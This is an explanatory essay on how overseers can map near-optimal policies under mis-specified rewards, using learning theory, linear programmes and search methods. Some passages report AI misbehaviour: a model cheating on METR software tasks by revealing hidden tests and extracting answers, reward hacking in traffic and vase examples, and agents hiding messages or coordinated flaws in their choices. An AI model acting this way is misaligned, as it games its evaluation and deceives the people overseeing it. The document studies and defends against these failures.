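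The participants were members of the public judging a toy task with an explicit scoring rule, which the researchers also used to choose the most revealing board. When the reward is mis-specified, nobody has the correct rule, and near-optimal policies score almost the same under the written one. It would therefore make more sense to choose the situation where the policies' behaviour differs most.

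People do not always understand a policy after seeing how it acts in unfamiliar situations. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), Frost, Watkins and colleagues steered agents into states they would not normally reach and showed users what happened next. On one task, users identified the agent's behaviour 36.4 per cent of the time. This was better than with two other methods but hardly better than guessing (33.3 per cent). The method made no significant difference on a second task. An overseer should therefore test whether viewers have understood a comparison, for example by asking them to predict what each policy will do next.

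### Why training settled on this policy

The comparison shows how the adopted policy differs from its alternatives, but it doesn't explain why training produced that policy instead of another. Training may have produced it because it scored slightly better, because it was simpler, or by chance. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical account of the simplicity explanation in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*.

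The analysis begins with an idealised learner that keeps a probability for every possible set of weights and updates them all as data arrive, whereas ordinary training keeps only one set. After n trajectories, the learner has multiplied each set's starting probability by about e^(−nG), where G is that set's regret. Sets with low regret therefore gain probability at the expense of the rest.

The total probability of a region of weights depends on the lowest regret in the region and on how many of its weights come close to that minimum. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures the second factor. As the allowed extra regret δ shrinks, the volume of nearby weights that stay within it shrinks in proportion to δ^λ.

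Suppose a policy has one weight, w, and its regret is w². The regret is at most δ when w lies between −√δ and √δ, so the volume is 2√δ and λ is ½. If we add a second weight that doesn't affect behaviour, λ is still ½. If the regret is instead w₁² + w₂², the permitted weights form a disc of area πδ, and λ is 1. Dividing δ by 100 then divides the volume by 100, whereas in the first case it divides the volume by 10. A policy with a low LLC is simple in the sense that its weights can vary in many directions with little increase in regret, but it doesn't necessarily have fewer weights.

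The free energy formula combines regret and simplicity. Within a region, only weights whose extra regret is less than about 1/n keep much probability, and their volume is roughly proportional to n^(−λ). The region's total probability is therefore about e^(−nG) · n^(−λ). Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the free energy:

F ≈ nG + λ ln n

The free energy is regret times the amount of data, n, plus the LLC times the logarithm of n. The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability. Because the first term grows much faster than the second, a simpler region with higher regret can be more probable when n is small, but the region with lower regret becomes more probable as n grows. When two policies have equal regret, the simpler one, with the lower LLC, is more probable at any large n. *Patterning* (2026) describes the same rule for models with equal loss.

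### A mouse, some cheese and three stages

Elliott and colleagues tested whether real training follows this pattern. They used a 13 × 13 grid with walls around the edge, simplified from an environment in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' work on goal misgeneralisation. A mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, and the reward shrinks by 2 per cent for every extra step. In 40 per cent of episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. The grid has only 14,520 states, so the researchers could calculate regret exactly.

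The network usually learned in three stages. First, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left corner and picked up the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Each stage lasted a long time, and the transitions between stages were quick.

The researchers estimated the LLC by repeatedly adding noise to a trained network's weights while pushing them towards lower regret, with a penalty to keep them near their starting point. The estimate is the average rise in regret multiplied by a constant, here 1,000. The table gives the results for 25 networks trained from different seeds.

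| Stage | Behaviour | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | towards the corner | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The LLC estimate rose sharply whenever regret fell, as the theory predicted. To test whether the LLC is just regret measured in another way, the researchers checked whether the averages for the three stages lay on a straight line, and found that they did not. The estimate also drifted down during the third stage while the behaviour stayed almost the same, so two networks with the same policy can have different LLCs.

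### How long a simpler policy can stay ahead

Suppose one policy is simpler and another has lower regret. Setting their free energies equal gives the amount of data at which the advantage passes from the first to the second:

n / ln n = (LLC gap) / (regret gap)

The gap in mean LLC between the first two stages is about 98. With an invented regret gap of 0.02, the right-hand side is 4,900 and n is about 53,000, so the idealised learner favours the simpler policy up to roughly 53,000 trajectories and the better-scoring one after that. The odds shift abruptly, from about 10²⁶ to 1 for the simpler policy at 50,000 trajectories to more than 10⁵⁰ to 1 against it at 60,000. With a regret gap of 0.002, the crossover would come at about 656,000 trajectories. The small differences in return that separate near-optimal policies can therefore take a very large number of trajectories to outweigh a difference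 in simplicity.

These figures are only an illustration. The regret gap is invented, and the LLC estimates depend on the noise, the penalty and the constant of 1,000. An estimate of 329 means that the noise raised regret by about 0.33 on average. That is a large rise, because the return can never exceed 1 and the LLC is defined by what happens as the allowed regret approaches zero. The estimates are probably better for ranking policies measured in the same way than for calculating when the crossover occurs. The crossover also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the true LLCs unchanged but would move the crossover from 53,000 trajectories to about 4,100.

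### From the idealised learner to real training

The experiment covers one toy environment, and the researchers chose its settings because they most often produced all three stages. The theorem also assumes that no trajectory can return more than the best policy's average from the same starting state. Environments without random events satisfy this if the network can represent an optimal policy. The delivery robot would violate it if its best route returned 95 when the lift was quick and 85 when it was slow, since 95 is more than the average of 90. The simpler policy in a crossover is usually only locally the best, and for any such policy the theorem needs a further technical condition, which has to be checked.

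The largest gap is between the idealised Bayesian learner and gradient descent. Elliott and colleagues call the relationship an open problem, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) offers some evidence of a connection. It argues that, with reasonable settings, gradient descent eventually spreads over a local region of weights much as a Bayesian learner would, except that some weights are harder for it to reach. A policy might therefore be common after training only because it is easy to reach from a random start.

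Model size is less of an obstacle. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports that researchers have applied the LLC and related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model with 9 billion. But those studies did not compare near-optimal policies.

### Simplicity, score or chance

Counting how often each behaviour appears in training runs from new seeds also helps to test the three explanations. If 20 runs give a mixture of A, B and C, chance probably played a large part in the original result. If 17 of the 20 follow A, something favours A, although the true share could be anywhere from about 62 to 97 per cent.

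To learn whether training favours A for its higher score or its simplicity, the overseer needs a second batch of runs in which A has no score advantage. Repeating the same training can't distinguish the two, because either would make A common. The designers could subtract one point from A's return, so that A and B both score 89, and train from 20 more seeds. They could also train a third batch for much longer.

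| Explanation for the adopted policy | Same training, new seeds | Returns made equal | Much longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| It scored slightly better | common | no longer favoured | still common |
| It is simpler | common | still common | gives way if an alternative scores better |
| Chance | one of several | one of several | usually one of several |

Suppose 17 of the first 20 runs followed A, but only 9 did once the returns were equal. A's extra point was then probably the main reason most of the first runs followed it. If 16 still followed A, the extra point explains little. If training had produced C, which scores two points less than B, a better score could not have been the reason.

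The gridworld experiment shows why one run is not enough. With some settings, the network passed through the corner-seeking stage with some seeds and skipped it with others. If training had stopped partway, the behaviour the designers saw could have depended on the seed. Other features were much more regular. When the second stage occurred, a simple formula based on the training settings predicted its timing to within about 9 per cent.

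If A stays common after its score advantage has gone, the overseer can estimate the LLC of several A networks and several B networks to check whether A is simpler. Each network should first finish training on the written reward, because the LLC is defined at a local minimum of regret and a policy found by adding noise is unlikely to be at one. If A's estimates are no lower than B's, A is more likely to be common because it is easy to reach from a random start. Continuing ordinary training from B's weights, as in the earlier test, would help to check this. If those runs stay at B even though runs from random weights nearly always end at A, the starting point matters more than any general tendency of training to favour A.

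## What the map says about risk from a mis-specified reward

The near-optimal policies an overseer has found, with their returns and harms, form a map of what the written reward permits. To judge the risk, the overseer needs to know how well or badly a policy can serve what the designers want while still scoring well on the written reward. In a small environment with known rules, a computer can work this out exactly.

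### The best and worst near-optimal policy

Return is linear in occupancy, and so is intended value if the designers' wishes can also take the form of a reward for each step. Let u(s, a) be the reward they would have written if they had thought of everything. For the delivery robot, this is the written reward minus 20 for the action that breaks the vase and minus 60 for the action that blocks the fire exit. The lowest intended value in the near-optimal set is then the answer to this problem:

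minimise Σ d(s, a) · u(s, a)

subject to

- Σₐ d(s, a) = μ(s) + Σ P(s | s′, a′) · d(s′, a′) for every state s
- Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a) ≥ (1 − ε) · J*
- d(s, a) ≥ 0

Here μ(s) is the chance that an episode starts in state s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the chance that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The first condition makes the number of visits to each state match the number of starts and arrivals there. Without it, the answer could be an impossible occupancy, such as one in which a robot delivers the parcel without walking anywhere. The second condition sets the tolerance. Maximising instead of minimising gives the highest intended value.

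This is a linear programme. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) sets out the same conditions on visits for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The state has to include the number of steps taken so far and anything the harms depend on, such as whether the vase is already broken. A floor of 100 squares, with a limit of 100 steps and two yes-or-no facts about harms to track, has 40,000 states. Four moves in each state give 160,000 unknowns, which a standard solver can handle.

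*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the possible occupancies form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat faces and no dents. The return threshold cuts off part of it, leaving a smaller convex polytope. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same for safety limits, which are also linear inequalities. Every intended value between the lowest and the highest therefore belongs to some near-optimal policy. Dividing d(s, a) in the solver's answer by the total number of visits to s gives the policy's probability of taking action a in s.

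### The four routes with random choice

If the robot can choose among its routes at random, the only unknowns are the shares of episodes in which it takes A, B, C and D. The routes' returns are 90, 89, 87 and 88, and their intended values are 70, 89, 87 and 28.

| Tolerance | Lowest intended value | How to reach it | Highest intended value | How to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | A | 70 | A |
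| 1% | 51.1 | A 55%, D 45% | 87.1 | A 10%, B 90% |
| 2% | 32.2 | A 10%, D 90% | 89 | B |
| 3% | 28 | D | 89 | B |

The minimum at 2 per cent is a mixture of A and D because D's return of 88 is just below the threshold of 88.2. Taking A in one episode out of ten raises the average return to the threshold, since (90 + 9 × 88) / 10 = 88.2. Route B has a lower return than A, so a mixture of B and D could use D in only 80 per cent of episodes and would have an intended value of 40.2.

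The geometry leads to the same answer. If a linear programme has a solution, it has one at a corner of the polytope. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves, for tasks with a long-run average cost, that the occupancies of deterministic policies generate the whole polytope, and the same is true here. The threshold adds corners where it cuts an edge between two such policies, so the worst near-optimal policy needs to mix at most two of them. Routes A and D separate at the first square, so the robot has to choose at random only there.

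How quickly the range widens as the tolerance grows also indicates the risk. Switching from A to D lowers return by 2 points and intended value by 42, so each point of return that the tolerance allows can lower intended value by 21. When the drop is this steep, a very harmful policy is only slightly worse under the written reward.

A robot can mix policies without choosing at random. One that blocks the exit whenever the corridor is busy, which happens in 90 per cent of episodes, has the same averages as one that blocks it in a random 90 per cent of episodes, if the crowd doesn't affect the robot's return. A robot that couldn't mix policies at all could follow only A or B at 2 per cent, for a range of 70 to 89.

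### The same calculation for predictive models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici developed a similar range for predictive models in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They first measure how much one model relies on a variable:

model reliance = error with the variable scrambled / error without scrambling

A value of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the variable, and 2 means scrambling the variable doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value among all models whose error is close to a reference model's.

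They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect the tool, so they studied models that predicted its scores for defendants in one Florida county. Their reference model had a reliance of 1.09 on race and sex. Among models within about 10 per cent extra error, reliance ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. One good model could thus not rely on race and sex at all, while scrambling them could raise another's error by 56 per cent. Someone who saw only the reference model would have learned little about this spread, just as someone who saw only route A's intended value of 70 could not infer the 28 or 89.

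*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) points out that such a range shows which values are possible but doesn't estimate the actual one. For policies, a range of 32.2 to 89 likewise doesn't show where the next training run will fall, or even which end is more likely.

The range is also hard to compute for large models, and *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* describes computing it for neural networks as an open problem. A policy that reads camera images has too many states for the linear programme, so an overseer has to rely on the search methods described earlier, which may miss the ends of the range.

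### What to do with the range

The right response depends on whether the adopted policy is harmful and on what else is in the near-optimal set.

| Adopted policy | Other near-optimal policies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| harmful | at least one is harmless | a small correction to the reward is enough |
| harmful | all are harmful | the reward needs a large change, or the task does |
| harmless | some are harmful | the reward is not what prevents the harm |
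| harmless | all are harmless | the reward rules out the listed harms at this tolerance |

The delivery robot is in the first row. Route A breaks a vase and B does not, so a penalty p for each broken vase makes B the better route when

p > (J(A) − J(B)) / (vases broken by A − vases broken by B)

Here that ratio is 1 / 1, so in theory any penalty above 1 puts B ahead. In practice, a penalty of 1.1 is too small, because B would lead by only 0.1 points and training could easily settle on A anyway. If A broke the vase in only one episode in 20, the penalty would have to exceed 1 / 0.05 = 20. The vase is worth 20 points to the designers, so in that case they would be indifferent between the two routes. The designers could also deploy B instead of adding a penalty.

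Correcting the reward for one harm can leave a route that causes another harm closer to the best return. With a vase penalty of 20 and no penalty for the exit, A's return falls to 70 and B becomes the best route with 89. Route D was two points behind the best route and is now one point behind. At a tolerance of 1 per cent, the lowest intended value therefore falls from 51.1 to 34.7, even though the best policy is now the one the designers want. Adding the exit penalty raises the lowest intended value to 88.1, so the range is worth recalculating after every correction.

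For the second row, suppose the only alternative to A is a harmless detour of 40 steps, with a return of 60. Retraining from new seeds or choosing a different near-optimal policy won't help. The vase penalty would have to exceed 30 for the detour to beat A. If the vase is worth only 20 to the designers, A is still the better policy for them, and the sensible remedy is to move the vase.

In the third row, training has produced B, but A and D are also within the tolerance. Something other than the reward, such as chance, simplicity or the starting weights, is keeping the robot off those routes. Another seed, further training or a new training method could lead the robot to take them. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, agents often followed an incentive that they had almost always ignored without it. The designers should penalise the harm or restrict the robot directly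 while it still behaves well.

The last row is reassuring only for harms that the overseer can detect and policies that the search could have found.

### When a more capable agent finds a worse policy

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied nine mis-specified rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using simulations of road traffic, a COVID-19 response, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They trained agents on each reward and scored the agents with a separate true reward. Five of the nine led to policies with low true reward. Because the other four did not, a reward can be wrong without doing much damage, so the overseer needs to look at the policies the reward favours.

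Two experiments with mis-specified rewards closely fit the idea of a near-optimal set. A traffic agent with finer control over acceleration earned about the same written reward as one with coarser control, but a lower true reward. A COVID-19 agent with more test results earned a similar written reward to one with fewer, and a slightly lower true reward.

In four of the nine cases, behaviour changed abruptly as the agent became more capable. One written reward measured the average speed of traffic where a side road joined a highway, although the designers wanted short journeys. Small networks let their cars join, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the side road, which raised the average speed because the highway traffic no longer had to brake. The stopped cars never finished their journeys.

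An overseer who searched only small networks could have found only harmless policies and put this reward in the last row of the table. The harmful policy scored higher than any of them, but training small networks did not produce it. The search should therefore also include networks larger than the adopted one, finer controls and longer training.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a policy's distance from a trusted policy reveals harm. They compared the probabilities that a trusted policy and an unknown one assigned to each action, then ranked the unknown policies by the average difference or by the spread of the differences over an episode. The table shows how often each measure would rank a randomly chosen problematic policy above a randomly chosen acceptable one, which guessing would do 50 per cent of the time.

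| Setting and type of mistake | Average, Jensen–Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Spread, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, too narrow an area | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, wrong quantity | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck traffic, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, wrong quantity | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

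Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are two ways to measure how far apart two probability distributions are. Every measure did poorly in at least one setting, and none was best in all. Each row covers only 10 to 23 policies, labelled by one researcher, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, the results suggest that an overseer shouldn't treat distance from a good policy as a measure of harm.

### Goals that training leaves open

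The range can also fail to reveal a risk when the written reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had apparently learned to look for something yellow.

Calculating the range in the training mazes would not have revealed this, because an agent that looks for lines and one that looks for yellow objects behave identically there and so have the same return and intended value. If the overseer kept the return threshold from the training mazes but measured intended value in the altered ones, the range would be too wide to be useful, because a policy that meets the threshold in training could do anything in the new mazes, from fetching the line to standing still.

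This is an extreme case of the third row: some near-optimal policies pursue the right goal, but the reward doesn't favour them. The outcome wasn't arbitrary, though, because the researchers saw the same behaviour across several training seeds. They expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal that are easier to learn or give more frequent feedback. The range doesn't show either tendency.

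In another maze, the agent was supposed to find cheese, which the researchers placed at random within a region in the top right corner. The agent kept using location as a guide even when the region covered several squares and going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward. It reliably looked for the cheese only when the region was quite large. Small differences in return may therefore not be enough to teach the right goal.

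Langosco and colleagues note that a policy exploiting a mis-specified reward scores well on that reward, whereas a policy that has learned the wrong goal scores badly on it in a new situation. An overseer can therefore look for wrong goals by running the near-optimal policies in altered environments and checking their return on the written reward, without specifying the intended value.

Another remedy is to change what counts as near-optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider training that minimises the largest expected regret instead of maximising average return. A policy with the wrong goal then can't offset failures in rare levels by doing well in common ones. They prove that a policy close enough to the new optimum can't fail in this way. In their experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust than standard training, although they didn't always find such a policy.

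### One language model under three scoring rules

The choice of scoring rule can also change the conclusions drawn about a large model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take.

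The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
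|---|---|---|
| counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The figures also describe only one model, so they are not a map of near-optimal alternatives. But they show how much a score can depend on whether the scoring method distinguishes honest solutions from dishonest ones.

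The second row of the earlier table could easily apply here. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly and gets credit for 20 more by cheating. If it tried those 20 honestly and solved five, its score would fall from 80 to 65, well below the threshold of 76 for a 5 per cent tolerance. Every near-optimal model might then cheat, and the developers would have to stop giving credit for cheating. If the model had cheated on only two tasks, an honest model could be near-optimal, and a small penalty would probably be enough.

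Detection is a further problem. METR took some reassurance from the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, and warned that much less of it in future models might mean that they had learned to hide it. A near-optimal model with no detected cheating may therefore be honest or just harder to catch. (METR conducted the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions as a result.)

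### An agent that exploits its freedom of choice

The lowest value in the range assumes the agent has settled on the worst near-optimal policy. Ordinary training has no particular tendency to produce that policy, but an agent with its own aims might choose it. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) call this the exploitable search problem. Tasks such as programming and research advice have many good answers, and an agent could choose among them for its own purposes without losing reward. For example, it could give sound advice on each experiment while never mentioning something its users have overlooked.

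The focus is on tasks where no single mistake is catastrophic but the agent's choices can add up to a catastrophe. Suppose a program has three modules, and the agent can write each in ten equally good ways. One version of each module contains a flaw that is harmless alone, but the three flaws together let an attacker in. An agent that chooses at random includes all three flaws in one program out of 1,000, on average. An agent that wants to let the attacker in can include them every time and earn the same reward.

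The agent could also hide a message in its choices. Choosing one of eight equally good answers can convey three bits, so 100 such choices can convey 300. Pfau and Irving reason that an agent that can't send much information this way will also find it hard to pursue a secret goal.

Their remedy is to make the agent choose at random. Existing methods can reward randomness directly, but an agent can satisfy them with trivial variation, such as new names for the variables in a program. They propose a game between two AI players instead:

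1. Bob chooses a test that labels some answers bad and doesn't show it to Alice.
2. Alice gives an answer.
3. If the answer passes Bob's test, Alice wins.
4. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can find an answer that passes and scores about as well.

Suppose there are four equally good answers. If Alice always gives the same one, Bob can learn to label it bad and win every time. If she chooses at random, Bob wins only a quarter of the time by labelling one answer bad. With unlimited computing power, Alice's best strategy is to spread her answers evenly over all high-reward answers. Restricting Bob to tests that a short prompt can describe could make the game ignore trivial variation.

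Pfau and Irving conclude only that at least half of Alice's answers will be good, assuming that every bad answer has a good one nearby with a similar reward. For the delivery robot, choosing among all four routes with equal probability gives an average intended value of 68.5, slightly worse than always taking A. An overseer who can recognise B as harmless should choose it. Randomising makes sense when nobody can tell the good answers from the bad ones and the harm requires many coordinated choices.

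One commenter on the proposal objected that the game could push a well-behaved agent to give bad answers half the time, because Bob could choose tests that label the good answers bad. Pfau and Irving replied that answers with harmful features are harder to combine without a visible loss of reward, so an agent that always behaves well is already close to the best strategy, but they have not tested this.

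### Staying close to a trusted policy

Reducing the agent's freedom is another option. Shihab and colleagues subtract a penalty for distance from a trusted policy:

adjusted return = J(π) − λ · TV(π, trusted policy)

TV is the total variation distance between occupancies, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the trusted policy has the best return, any policy whose adjusted return is within α of the trusted policy's has a TV of at most α / λ from it. On a 6 × 6 grid with 252 equally short paths and α = 0.01, 16 paths were within α when λ was 0.02, two when it was 0.05, and only the trusted one when it was 0.10.

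Suppose the delivery robot's designers trust B. Its distance from A was 0.73 in the earlier example, so A's adjusted return falls below B's when λ exceeds about 1.4. The guarantee doesn't apply, because B isn't the best policy by the written reward, but the penalty still makes B preferable to A without anyone having to mention the vase. The penalty also lowers the adjusted return of the harmless route C, because distance counts good and bad differences alike.

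The same commenter preferred keeping a language model close to how a person would continue its work. Pfau and Irving replied that this would limit the model to human ability and require people to keep supplying examples.

### Why not put the intended value in the reward?

One objection is that the range calculation requires the intended value. A designer who could write that value down would have used it as the reward and would not need the map.

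That is true of a complete statement of what the designers want, but much of the work needs only a partial list of harms. The earlier calculation of how often a near-optimal policy could block the exit needed no penalties, and the same method works for the vase.

| Tolerance | Episodes with a broken vase | Episodes with a blocked exit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 10–100% | 0–45% |
| 2% | 0–100% | 0–90% |
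| 3% | 0–100% | 0–100% |

The designers may not need precise penalties to choose a policy. If they can't agree whether the penalty for breaking a vase should be 5 points or 500, they can still agree on B, which leaves the vase intact and scores only one point less than the trained policy.

People can also recognise harms they didn't think to list. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces some mis-specified rewards to users' mistaken beliefs about the agent and their limited ability to predict what it will do. It proposes asking users questions to identify their original intent. The delivery robot's designers may have left out the vase because they assumed the robot would go around it. Seeing A and B side by side would correct that assumption, and choosing between them is easier than listing everything that matters.

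The risk of evasion is also a reason to keep some checks out of the reward. Pan and colleagues warn that a detector of bad behaviour used in training has to withstand deliberate evasion, because the policy will learn to get around it. A robot trained to reduce a camera's count of broken vases might learn to push the pieces out of view. A search for alternatives with a low count could find the same trick, so a person should still watch the policies it selects.

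The objection still holds for harms that aren't on any list and that reviewers can't recognise. Another commenter on Pfau and Irving's proposal noted that some flaws in an AI system's work may be too subtle for people to recognise even with the best possible explanation. In such a case, a map can show that two policies differ, but nobody will know which one is harmful.

### Evidence from large models

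None of the studies named so far maps the near-optimal alternatives to a large model and then checks whether the map predicted harm. Such a study may exist, but for now the readings of the map rest on arithmetic and small simulations. Pan and colleagues came closest when they tested distance measures, with mixed results.

The remedies for exploitable search also lack evidence. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of a research agenda from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls for a simple benchmark of the problem and for tests of several training methods that might prevent it. AISI knows of no prior work on either. As one test, Pfau and Irving suggest training a model on code with security flaws until it writes such code itself, then training it on their game. If the rate of flaws returned to normal reasonably quickly, they would be fairly confident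 that the game was useful.

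## Errors in the map and how to test for them

An overseer's map of near-optimal policies can include a policy that is not near-optimal or leave out one that is. The first error could lead the designers to replace the adopted policy with a worse one. The second could convince them that no policy causing a particular harm can earn near-optimal reward, when the search merely failed to find one.

### How luck inflates the best score

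A search that keeps the policies with the best scores also tends to keep the luckiest. Suppose 1,000 variants of a language model are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 65 per cent, and each variant answers a different set of 200 questions. The standard deviation of their scores is then

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 3.4 percentage points

The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so selection error would make the best variant appear about 11 points better than it is.

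In practice, all the variants usually answer the same questions, which reduces the error because much of the luck in which questions were chosen affects their scores in the same way. Suppose every variant gets the same 120 questions right and the same 60 wrong, and guesses on the other 20 with an even chance of success. Their scores then differ only on those 20 questions, and the best of 1,000 variants appears only about 3.5 points better than it is. Real models fall between this case and fully independent errors. When Dufour and colleagues perturbed certain single components of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the copies' scores on 200 shared questions had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points, compared with about 3.3 if their errors had been independent.

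Testing every variant on the same 20 questions doesn't remove the error, because the winner is still the variant whose guesses happened to suit those questions. Only testing it on new questions can show how much of its lead was luck. The best copy in Dufour and colleagues' search lost most of its gain on new questions.

In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) found that selection scores could separate bad candidate models from good ones, but not good ones from the best. They searched around a language model's weights with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose what to try next. They then scored all 200 candidates from one GSM8K run on two further sets of questions. Among the weaker candidates, all three scores rose together. Among the strongest,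 the selection score rose from about 80 to 88 per cent, while the other two stayed at about 79 and 68 per cent.

A more effective search can make the problem worse. With a small model on MATH-500, Bayesian optimisation raised the selection score from 37.0 to 44.6 per cent, more than any other method tested, while accuracy on new questions fell from 30.7 to 28.6 per cent. A longer search doesn't help either. Gan and Isola point out that the best score on the selection questions cannot fall as the number of copies grows, so a rising best score isn't evidence of a better model.

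More selection questions help. When Cendra and colleagues used 1,000 questions instead of 200, accuracy on held-out questions rose from about 68.2 to 70.6 per cent in the worst of nine runs and from 71.0 to 73.5 per cent in the best. The overseer still needs a fresh test set and should use it only once. If the overseer scores 50 finalists on that set and picks the highest scorer, the winner's score is inflated too.

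### Policies that pass the threshold by chance

An overseer usually wants to find every policy within the tolerance, not just the best one. Suppose the adopted model's true accuracy is 65 per cent and the tolerance is 5 per cent of that, which puts the threshold at 61.75 per cent. A variant with a true accuracy of 58 per cent will pass a 200-question test about 14 per cent of the time. If 600 of 1,000 variants have this accuracy and the other 400 are as good as the adopted model, about 85 of the poor variants will pass and about 67 of the good ones will fail. About one in five of the policies on the map will then fall outside the tolerance.

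A second test with 2,000 new questions would remove nearly all of the 85 poor variants that passed the first test, but it couldn't recover the 67 good ones that failed. It therefore makes sense to set a lower threshold in the first test. At 58 per cent, only about 6 good variants would fail, although some 320 poor ones would go on to the second test.

Harm records need the same treatment as scores. Suppose 100 policies each break the vase in 5 per cent of deliveries, and the overseer watches 20 deliveries by each. About 36 of the policies will break nothing in those 20 deliveries. If the overseer picks one of them for its clean record, that policy will be no safer than the other 64.

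### Lucky policies in a behaviour archive

MAP-Elites, the archive method described earlier, keeps the best policy in each cell, so selection error can occur in every cell. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, warn that when results vary between runs, the final collection can consist mostly of mediocre policies that scored well by luck. *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) adds that luck can also distort a policy's descriptor and put the policy in the wrong cell.

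For example, suppose returns in the cell for delivery routes that harm nothing vary by a standard deviation of 10 points. If the search runs 100 policies once each, all with a true return of 80, the best will score about 105 on average. Route B, with a true return of 89, has only about a 5 per cent chance of beating that in a single episode, so the archive will probably reject it, and the first kind of error will have caused the second. Running the stored policy again would correct its recorded return to 80 but wouldn't restore B.

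Flageat and Cully check an archive by running every stored policy 512 times and sorting the policies into a corrected archive by their median return and behaviour. Earlier studies averaged 50 runs. Accidents that happen in only 1 per cent of runs don't change the median, so an overseer should count them separately. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* proposes reporting how much of the archive's score, the sum of its policies' returns, is lost in the corrected version. If the sum falls from 267 to 240, the loss is about 10 per cent.

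It is better to prevent the error during the search, most simply by running each new policy several times before comparing it with the stored one. One of Flageat and Cully's methods instead reruns every stored policy in each round, so a policy that was stored because of a lucky result stays only if its later results are also good. This also favours policies that behave consistently. For instance, a robot that hops on one leg is more likely to fall if it starts with the wrong leg raised than a robot that uses both legs equally.

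### Why a search misses policies

A search can miss route B for three main reasons:

- It stays too close to the adopted policy's weights or cannot get past an obstacle that the reward penalises.
- It finds B but treats it as another copy of A, because the measure of difference ignores the vase.
- The simulator contains no vase, so nothing separates the harmful route from the harmless one.

More searching can fix only the first problem, and even then success can depend on luck. Cendra and colleagues made ten runs with a 3-billion-weight model. One run found a candidate that scored 34.5 per cent on new Countdown questions, while the average for all ten was 19.7 per cent. Later runs never found that region again, even when they searched the same small slice of weight space. An overseer who had made only one run would probably have concluded that nothing so good existed nearby.

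### Planting a known alternative

One way to estimate how much a search misses is to give it something to find. The test has three steps:

1. Someone who isn't running the search builds several near-optimal alternatives, for example by training copies of the adopted policy to take route B.
2. The overseer mixes these policies with copies of the adopted one and checks whether the measure of difference picks them out.
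3. The overseer runs the search without the planted policies and checks whether it finds the same behaviours by itself.

If the second step fails, the measure needs work, but if only the third fails, the problem is in the search. The search's recovery rate is the share of planted behaviours it finds. If it finds 14 of 20, the rate is 70 per cent, but with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent.

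Software engineers use a similar method, mutation testing, in which they insert faults into a program to see whether their tests catch them. *PRL a Mutation Testing Pipeline for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this to reinforcement learning, using artificial faults based on real ones from software repositories. According to the paper, the approach is especially promising if the inserted faults resemble real ones. The same condition applies to planted alternatives. If all 20 plants are slight detours from A, a high recovery rate is not evidence that the search would find a completely different route.

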